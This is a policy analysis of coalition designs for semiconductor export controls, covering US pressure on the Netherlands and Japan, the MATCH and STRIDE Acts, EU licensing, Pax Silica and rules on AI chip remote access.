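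CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* credits the Biden administration with taking the allies' concerns seriously, including their wish for secrecy. A secret deal gives China less to react to, which could reduce the harm from retaliation, but it also hides any private threats. American negotiators may not have needed to make one, since everyone at the table knew that ASML used American parts. In 2020, the Dutch had also adopted their own security reasons for restricting chip technology. The 2023 controls are therefore good evidence that allies can tighten their rules without a public threat, but weak evidence that pressure played no part.

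#### 2024

By 2024 Washington had found a better way to apply pressure. BIS had claimed control over two older ASML machines, and the Dutch could end that claim by requiring their own export licenses, which they did in September. The Dutch gained some sovereignty by complying, instead of losing it. In the example, changing a loss of 3 to a gain of 3 lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.40.

BIS offered a similar deal when it widened the FDPR in December. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the exemptions as a reward for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands whose controls were in line with American policy. The exemptions were already planned in July, when two people familiar with the rule said it would spare Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US exempts allies from new China chip equipment export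 rule* (2024).

BIS left South Korea off the December list. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* explains that South Korea and Singapore had not yet aligned their controls with American ones, so their toolmakers faced licence requirements. The two governments' later actions would help test how well the threat of licensing works.

Pressure to end servicing was less successful. The Netherlands and Japan continued to allow it after the American delegation visited The Hague in April 2024. Jeffrey Kessler, who became head of BIS in 2025, later threatened unilateral action if countries such as these did not match American controls. Bits&Chips' *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* notes that he didn't specify which controls they had failed to match, and suggests limits on servicing as one possibility.

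A threat is less useful if its target can't tell what would satisfy the country making it. Nephew criticises American sanctions more generally for leaving this unclear and for adding new aims over time. The MATCH Act sets out its demands much more clearly than its terms for relief.

#### 2026

Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act doesn't show what the Netherlands would do if the bill became law, because a government has good reason to lobby before a vote even if it plans to comply afterwards. The Dutch government has left room for a deal. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has criticised the act but promised to look for "a common solution", according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

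The Dutch were also appealing to a divided Washington, as European governments did in 1982. IO+ reported on December 8 that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill too broad and wanted it amended, but expected enough political support to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China. Shepardson and Freifeld link the momentum behind the bill and two other chip measures to a controversy over Chinese access to Nvidia's chips, so American politics, as well as allied behaviour, helped the bill advance that autumn.

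If the bill passes and the Dutch then adopt new controls, the threat might be only part of the reason. The bill could put €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk, according to an estimate by Morningstar, an investment research firm, cited by ABC News. But Morningstar also expected ASML to find other buyers for most of those machines. If those buyers cut the value of selling in the example from 10 to 7, the threshold would fall from 0.80 to 0.60 without any change in the threat. A Dutch concession during a shortage would therefore be weak evidence of how the Dutch would respond when ASML needed its Chinese customers.

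Nobody can be sure how likely enforcement is. A legal duty to impose controls makes the threat more believable than an official's warning would, but the administration could still be reluctant to carry it out.

### Costs that come later

Even a successful threat can make the next agreement harder. In 1981 Reagan asked Japan to stop Komatsu from selling pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union. Nephew recounts that ten days after Japan's prime minister agreed, the Commerce Department licensed Caterpillar, Komatsu's American competitor, to sell the same kind of machine there. A Japanese official who remembered this would want proof that American firms were giving up sales too. Even CNAS accepts this point, and wants tighter American controls on chips alongside the MATCH Act.

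Distrust may also spread to other issues. CSIS says allies could fear tariffs, or the loss of American weapons and intelligence, if they don't comply with American export controls. That fear might produce quicker concessions at first, but Drezner's theory suggests it would also make allies expect more disputes and therefore resist harder.

An ally that complies unwillingly can also enforce the rules weakly. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tried to explain why sanctions with more international support had not been more successful. He concluded that countries often agree to cooperate and then backslide, especially when no international organisation holds the coalition together. In his words, "a small and sturdy stick is better than a large and brittle one". The target of a large but unreliable coalition can wait for its members to backslide.

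Allies could easily backslide on chip tools, because a government that keeps its licensing decisions secret could approve more sales without changing its rules. But Drezner studied sanctions meant to change a government's behaviour, whereas chip-tool controls are meant to deny China equipment. Even an unreliable coalition might delay some Chinese fabs, so his results may understate how useful weak cooperation would be here.

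Drezner's evidence is also not fully independent of Martin's, because both scholars relied partly on a collection of cases assembled by the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. Only 10 of the 110 cases that Drezner lists involved significant international cooperation, a small sample for drawing lessons about coalitions.

The loss of business for American suppliers is even harder to measure. According to Nephew, American companies found it harder after 1982 to export to European firms that feared another embargo, but he gives no figure for the lost sales. Foreign toolmakers could become just as wary of American parts, even though replacing those parts would rarely exempt a machine from the FDPR.

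Farrell and Newman expect countries to stay in existing networks until staying does them more harm than good. In 2019 European governments were already exploring ways to finance trade outside the American financial system, though Farrell and Newman thought the practical effect might be small at first. Chip tools take years to design, so a move away from American parts could begin long before it appeared in trade figures.

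## Which coalition designs can survive allied resistance?

The longest-lasting controls depend on very few governments and leave each one in charge of its own licences. The Dutch have refused to send EUV machines to China since 2019, through changes of government in both Washington and The Hague. Controls that cover more tools, or servicing as well, need either more willing allies or a threat in place of their consent.

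Governments can combine the designs in this table. The MATCH Act, for example, uses the first four.

| Design | What it covers | Who must agree | Who enforces it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of tools no rival can supply | EUV, perhaps immersion DUV | The one or two governments whose firms make them | National licensing officers | China builds a substitute or finds a workaround |
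| Named plants | Almost any tool, for a few buyers | Every government with a competing supplier | National officials and the sellers, who check customers | Buyers move work to unlisted companies |
| Equivalence exemption | Tools on both countries' lists | The exporting country | That country's licensing officers | Either government changes its rules |
| Deadline backed by imposed controls | Tools, parts and servicing | No ally, once the deadline passes | BIS, against foreign firms | The law expires or Washington ignores it |
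| Small formal regime of supplier states | Whatever the members put on the list | All members | Each member, with shared information | One member blocks updates or leaves |
| EU-level licensing | Exports from all 27 member states | EU governments and the European Parliament | An EU authority | EU lawmakers repeal it |
| Compensation or shared burdens | Losses from any of the other designs | The governments that pay | Budgets and trade agreements | The payments stop |

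### A short list

A control is more likely to last when fewer governments can break it. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of keeping a control for four years, they decide independently, and a single departure lets China buy the tool. The control has a 90% chance of surviving if it depends on one government, 81% if it depends on two, 73% on three and 53% on six. The 90% is invented, but with any figure below 100%, the chance of survival falls as governments are added.

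Export controls on EUV machines depend on the Dutch government, the only one that hosts a maker of finished machines. Controls on immersion DUV machines also depend on the Japanese government, because both ASML and Nikon make them. Etching tools are a poor fit for a short list of controlled tools, since China's own models are already nearly good enough to replace foreign ones.

A short list's main weakness is that it leaves other routes open. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and a list limited to lithography would not stop CXMT from buying etchers for high-bandwidth memory. James Lewis, of the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that chips a decade or so behind the best are good enough for modern weapons. If he is right, a short list does little to serve the legal purpose of the Dutch controls, which is to keep chips out of weapons. It does more to limit large-scale AI, which needs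 huge numbers of efficient chips.

### Named plants

Listing particular plants lets governments block sales of many kinds of tools to them without hurting those that make chips for cars. CNAS supports this part of the MATCH Act, which would add Hua Hong and CXMT to the Chinese chipmakers that American controls already restrict.

Allies would find this design harder to adopt than a tool list. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* found that allies can generally control chip tools that no multilateral regime covers, but often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. They would therefore need new legal powers, and publishing the names of Chinese companies would invite retaliation.

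Governments could instead exchange a confidential list of plants and tell their licensing officers to refuse sales to those plants. That would give Beijing less to react to. But it would work only for tools that already need a licence, so the plants could keep buying tools that don't.

If allies don't restrict the same companies, Washington may shorten its own list. Fortune (2024) reported in November that the next American rule would mostly list Chinese toolmakers and spare many fabs. This was a partial win for Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. They had argued for months against unilateral restrictions on important Chinese companies, including six Huawei suppliers, because Japan and the Netherlands had not agreed to the toughest limits.

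A list of named companies can also become outdated. Once SMIC has licensed its newest processes to Hua Hong, a rule that names only SMIC misses part of China's advanced production. A rule that automatically covers affiliates would help with subsidiaries but not with independent companies, and Washington has already suspended its own version as part of a truce with Beijing.

### Equivalence exemptions

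The equivalence exemption has the best record of getting an ally to widen its controls. It let the Dutch government gain authority by cooperating. In 2024 the Dutch took over licensing of two older immersion machines, and the American claim over them lapsed.

Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States uses a newer design that goes further. Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations in return for better access to the American market. *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, an article in the American law and policy journal Just Security, offers this as a model for other allies. It argues that matching controls would make the American rule unnecessary and remove China's basis for punishing firms that obey it, so an ally that adopted them would be asserting its sovereignty.

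An ally with its own controls decides on each licence. But Beijing has a separate decree for restrictions that an ally adopts itself, so matching American controls changes the legal risk without removing it. Taiwan has promised to copy an American rule, whereas the Dutch replaced one with their own. The Dutch government could defend its own rule in parliament much more easily than a copied one.

The exemption also rewards governments for having rules, regardless of how they apply them. The allies could fix this by confidentially exchanging the number of applications, approvals and refusals for each type of plant. That would be a smaller concession than accepting American decisions, and it would let Washington check its suspicions before threatening anyone.

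### Deadlines

A deadline backed by imposed controls has the broadest coverage, because Washington doesn't need allied consent once the deadline has passed. On December 9, 2026, the MATCH Act was still awaiting final votes as part of the defence bill. According to a report relayed by Techkoll, Senator Jim Banks called the act and the two chip measures beside it the most extensive export-control legislation in American history. IO+ reported that Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma was due to hold talks on the act in Washington on December 9 and 10.

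Lewis thinks the act puts American negotiators at a severe disadvantage. He notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement took almost three years to negotiate, while the first version of the bill gave allies 150 days. The comparison is a little unfair, since Wassenaar's founders had to create an institution that included Russia, while a Dutch minister can quickly add a machine to an existing list. It is fairer for controls on servicing and on named plants, where several governments might have to pass new laws.

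The design could backfire after the deadline. An ally that refused to comply would have no licensing system for the newly restricted sales and little reason to help BIS investigate them. Washington would then have to enforce the broadest rules of any design with the fewest people. The House drafts don't promise to lift the American controls once an ally complies. Such a promise would give allies more reason to handle licensing and enforcement themselves.

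### A successor to CoCom

Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0" of six members: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The group would control chipmaking tools first and add the rest of the supply chain later. Such proposals go back at least to CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, which responded to the American controls of October 2022. A small group would solve Wassenaar's most obvious problem, which is that Russia has a vote.

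The legal vehicle would be the Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in late April 2026. It would tell the secretary of state to seek common controls with allies. CongressDocket's *Multilateral semiconductor technology supply chain coordination*, a summary of the bill, lists objectives that go well beyond tools:

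- limits on servicing, technical help and the transfer of designs
- common controls on materials such as photoresist and specialty gases
- joint monitoring to stop evasion and backfilling
- shared information about risks and final users

Just Security describes the STRIDE Act as the carrot and the MATCH Act as the stick. The original CoCom was also backed by a threat, the Battle Act of 1951, under which the United States could end all aid to any country that let controlled technology reach the Soviet bloc. That threat suited a Europe still rebuilding after the war. The Netherlands and Japan don't depend on American aid today, so Washington would have to threaten to impose tariffs or cut military support, and making such threats over chip tools could damage much larger interests.

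CSIS doubts that the State Department has the expertise for its part of the STRIDE Act, which includes recommending when Commerce should use the foreign direct product rule. Coalition members would also have to agree on the threat. Lewis points out that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that Washington has seemed accommodating to Moscow. During the Cold War, export controls targeted the country that threatened Western Europe.

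The wording of the rules could narrow that difference. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes export-control regimes from trade sanctions. Members of a regime agree on which items are sensitive and on criteria for approving sales, while sanctions single out a state or buyer to change its behaviour. European governments that insist on country-neutral rules could join an export-control regime more easily. A six-member group that openly named China as its target would look to them like a sanctions campaign.

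None of the other five proposed members has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so a treaty that included it would provoke Beijing. Informal participation would be safer. The group would also need a rule for adding tools to the control list. If every member has a veto, each addition must wait for the slowest government to agree. If a majority can add tools, the Dutch could have to restrict ASML after voting against it, which is close to what they object to now. A coalition that required consensus for additions and set a fixed date for reviewing each tool would probably last longest, but its list would be short.

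### Licensing from Brussels

The EU has a common control list, but each member state decides on its own licences. Since 2025 the European Commission has used the common list to get around Russia's veto at Wassenaar. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry network, says centralising this power is meant to keep any member from facing outside pressure alone.

In September 2026 the Commission added equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks, machines that clean one wafer at a time, and some advanced computing chips to the EU's export control list, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The Netherlands had put some cleaning tools on its national list in 2025. A member state with a toolmaker can therefore impose controls first, and the EU can later extend them to companies that might export the same tool from another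 member state.

Moving licensing decisions to Brussels would be a much bigger step. The European Commission (2026) has begun an overall evaluation of the EU's export-control law to identify its shortcomings. But changing who issues licences would take new legislation, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Dutch ministers tell Washington that export licensing is part of national security policy, and that argument would also count against moving it to Brussels.

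EU licensing would make it harder for China to single out the Netherlands, because 27 countries would have made the decision, and a new Dutch government couldn't reverse it alone. But Beijing could lobby all 27 governments, and most of their countries have no toolmaker and plenty of other trade with China. The decisions might therefore last longer but be more lenient.

Before an EU member state approves an export, it must already consult any other member that recently refused an essentially identical one. Japan and the United States could negotiate a similar arrangement with the EU. Each government would keep the final decision on its own exports, but a buyer refused by one country would find it harder to buy from another.

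### Who would pay?

Recent proposals for sharing the burden of export controls mostly concern fairness between countries. CNAS wants Washington to accept tighter controls on its own AI chips, and Just Security proposes compensating allies with better trading terms. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue, Elly Rostoum, a policy fellow at CEPA, asked why Europeans should forgo sales of lithography machines if the United States was willing to make money from export licences.

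None of these proposals would compensate a toolmaker directly. Under the assumptions used above for ASML, a full year of controls would block €6.7 billion of sales, but the company would lose only €3.1 billion after selling some of the machines elsewhere. A fund that paid for every blocked sale would spend more than twice what the company lost. It would also be hard to explain to taxpayers when ASML had just reported a record quarter.

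A guarantee that paid out only if other demand fell would make more sense. If ASML could resell only 20% of the blocked machines instead of 60%, its loss would rise from €3.1 billion to €5.5 billion. The Dutch government would then be under the most pressure to relax the controls. Governments could limit the loss by subsidising new fabs in their own countries and timing the orders for a slump. Canon and Nikon might need help sooner, because neither has a queue of EUV customers.

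Sharing the cost would be harder than it sounds. If the United States, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands divided ASML's €3.1 billion loss in proportion to the size of their economies, the Dutch would pay about €100 million and the Americans more than €2 billion. Congress is unlikely to send that much to ASML, the main beneficiary of the gaps in export rules that Congress complains about. American toolmakers would also ask for the same treatment.

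Compensating toolmakers would also not help others hurt by Chinese retaliation. In the Nexperia dispute, carmakers suffered most of the losses. Shared stocks of critical minerals, or a promise to supply an ally whose imports China had cut, could reduce such losses. Either would also be easier to defend politically than a payment to ASML.

### What resistance does to the rules

Allied resistance has shaped every design that governments have tried. A minister under pressure from Washington looks for the version that does the least damage at home, and this tends to change the rules in four ways.

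To survive allied resistance, a coalition shortens its list of controlled tools, because each added tool means another company loses sales. Its rules stop naming China, to reduce the risk of retaliation. Each country still issues its own licenses, so ministers can tell parliament that they haven't given up control. Servicing stays mostly legal, because banning it means regulating what engineers do as well as what companies ship, and can break contracts that customers have already signed.

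These compromises help a coalition last, but they also make its members suspicious of one another. Secret licensing decisions under a neutral rule are as hard for Washington to check as they are for China to attack. When Chinese fabs improve, members of Congress can reasonably suspect that an ally was lenient, and Washington attaches a threat to its next demand.

Negotiation also gives buyers time to stockpile. Just Security describes how Chinese firms did this with older immersion machines between the January 2023 understanding and the wider Dutch controls of September 2024. It overstates the gap by treating the machines as exempt from licensing throughout, since BIS claimed control over sales to advanced fabs from late 2023. Still, an interim freeze on new orders would have limited the stockpiling, and allies might accept a freeze of a few months more readily than a permanent ban.

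### From tools to computing power

The United States needs less help from allies to control exports of AI chips than exports of chipmaking tools, because American companies design the best AI chips. Resistance to chip controls comes mainly from customers.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips with few limits. Most other countries faced licences and caps, and China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries were largely shut out. The rule split the EU's single market by putting ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected to being kept at least a generation behind the frontier.

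The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and partner governments protested. The rule failed mainly because it ranked friendly countries and put most of them in the second tier. It also came from an outgoing administration, so nobody in power had to defend it.

Washington withdrew a later proposal for worldwide licensing before formally issuing it, according to researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. In March 2026, Digital Watch's *AI chips exports face tighter US oversight under new proposal* described the draft, which would have required foreign buyers to get American approval, with more scrutiny for bigger orders.

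#### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, by contrast, requires very little of its members. The United States launched it in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. The Atlantic Council observes that Pax Silica recruits countries for what they can contribute, such as Australian minerals or Japanese chipmaking. In its paper *Pax Silica*, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the initiative a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

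Even so, Europeans hesitated. *EU splits on US-led initiative* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the EU's main worry was a new American export-control regime that could fragment the single market. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the Netherlands waited until it could sign on the same day as the European Commission. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Euronews for French critics' description of the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". It also cites a Financial Times report that membership would reach 24 countries by the end of that week in June.

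Gore-Langton writes that the Dutch cabinet hoped to look like a reliable partner and so convince Congress that existing limits on ASML were enough. This had not worked by December 9. Membership did not lead the two sides to agree on tools.

By the summer of 2026, Pax Silica included the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea. Those five could use its meetings to discuss tool controls without founding a new institution. The full membership would be too broad for that, since it includes countries such as Panama that make no lithography machines. The group may be more useful for making retaliation less painful. The Atlantic Council proposes a fund to build mineral refineries in the countries that mine the ore, which would reduce the members' dependence on China.

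#### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company that can't import an advanced AI chip can rent one in another country. On November 16, 2026, BIS filed a rule to restrict this, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere if they know the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country.

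Morrison Foerster says the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of those chips. Operators can't avoid it by spreading a customer across several sites, because the rule combines the totals of data centres that work as one. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

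This rule has a better chance of lasting than the Diffusion Rule did, because it restricts Chinese customers and leaves the host country free to use the same chips. Washington can also enforce it without going through a foreign court, because a data-centre operator that breaks the rule may not get its next shipment. Officials would still need local help to find out who is really renting the machines.

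Another part of the rule repeats the old mistake. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that the chips might be diverted, but it exempts qualifying American-owned companies there. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and had already complained about its place in the Diffusion Rule. A Singaporean cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Singapore may be able to get without one.

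The new rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control-list entry for AI model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which allies might have expected to disappear with the rest. Even when governments that resist a broad control get it withdrawn, some of its legal powers can survive.

### What could break a coalition?

A change of government is the most predictable risk. Dutch and Japanese ministers can revoke their tool lists by regulation, and BIS can rewrite most of its rules the same way. A statute such as the MATCH Act is harder to repeal, but a president can enforce it weakly. An EU list would be slower to change than a Dutch one. The EUV ban survived several elections without a statute or an EU list, probably because every new government inherited it and no competitor was making the sales.

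A bargain between Washington and Beijing could do more damage, because allies would have no say in it. The 2025 truce already suspended the American Affiliates Rule and the Chinese rare-earth rule. The remote-access rule could become part of the next deal, since China's foreign ministry has complained, according to People's Daily, that it conflicts with understandings between the two countries. CSIS warns that a law like the MATCH Act would make such trades harder for the White House. That restriction is one of the few parts of the act that would appeal to an ally. Allies could also protect themselves with a clause that ended their own commitments if Washington relaxed its matching controls.

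Chinese technical progress would weaken some coalition designs faster than others. In December 2025, China began requiring fabs to buy at least half their equipment from domestic makers, CSIS reports. Allied toolmakers will therefore lose some Chinese sales even if their governments don't join a coalition, so joining would cost those companies less revenue. But the controls will also deny China less, starting with etching and deposition, where its own tools are closest to foreign ones. In lithography, by contrast, domestic machines meet only about 1% of China's needs. If a coalition stopped controlling each tool once China could make it in quantity, its list would shrink to lithography machines and their parts, and it would depend mainly on the Netherlands, Japan and Germany.
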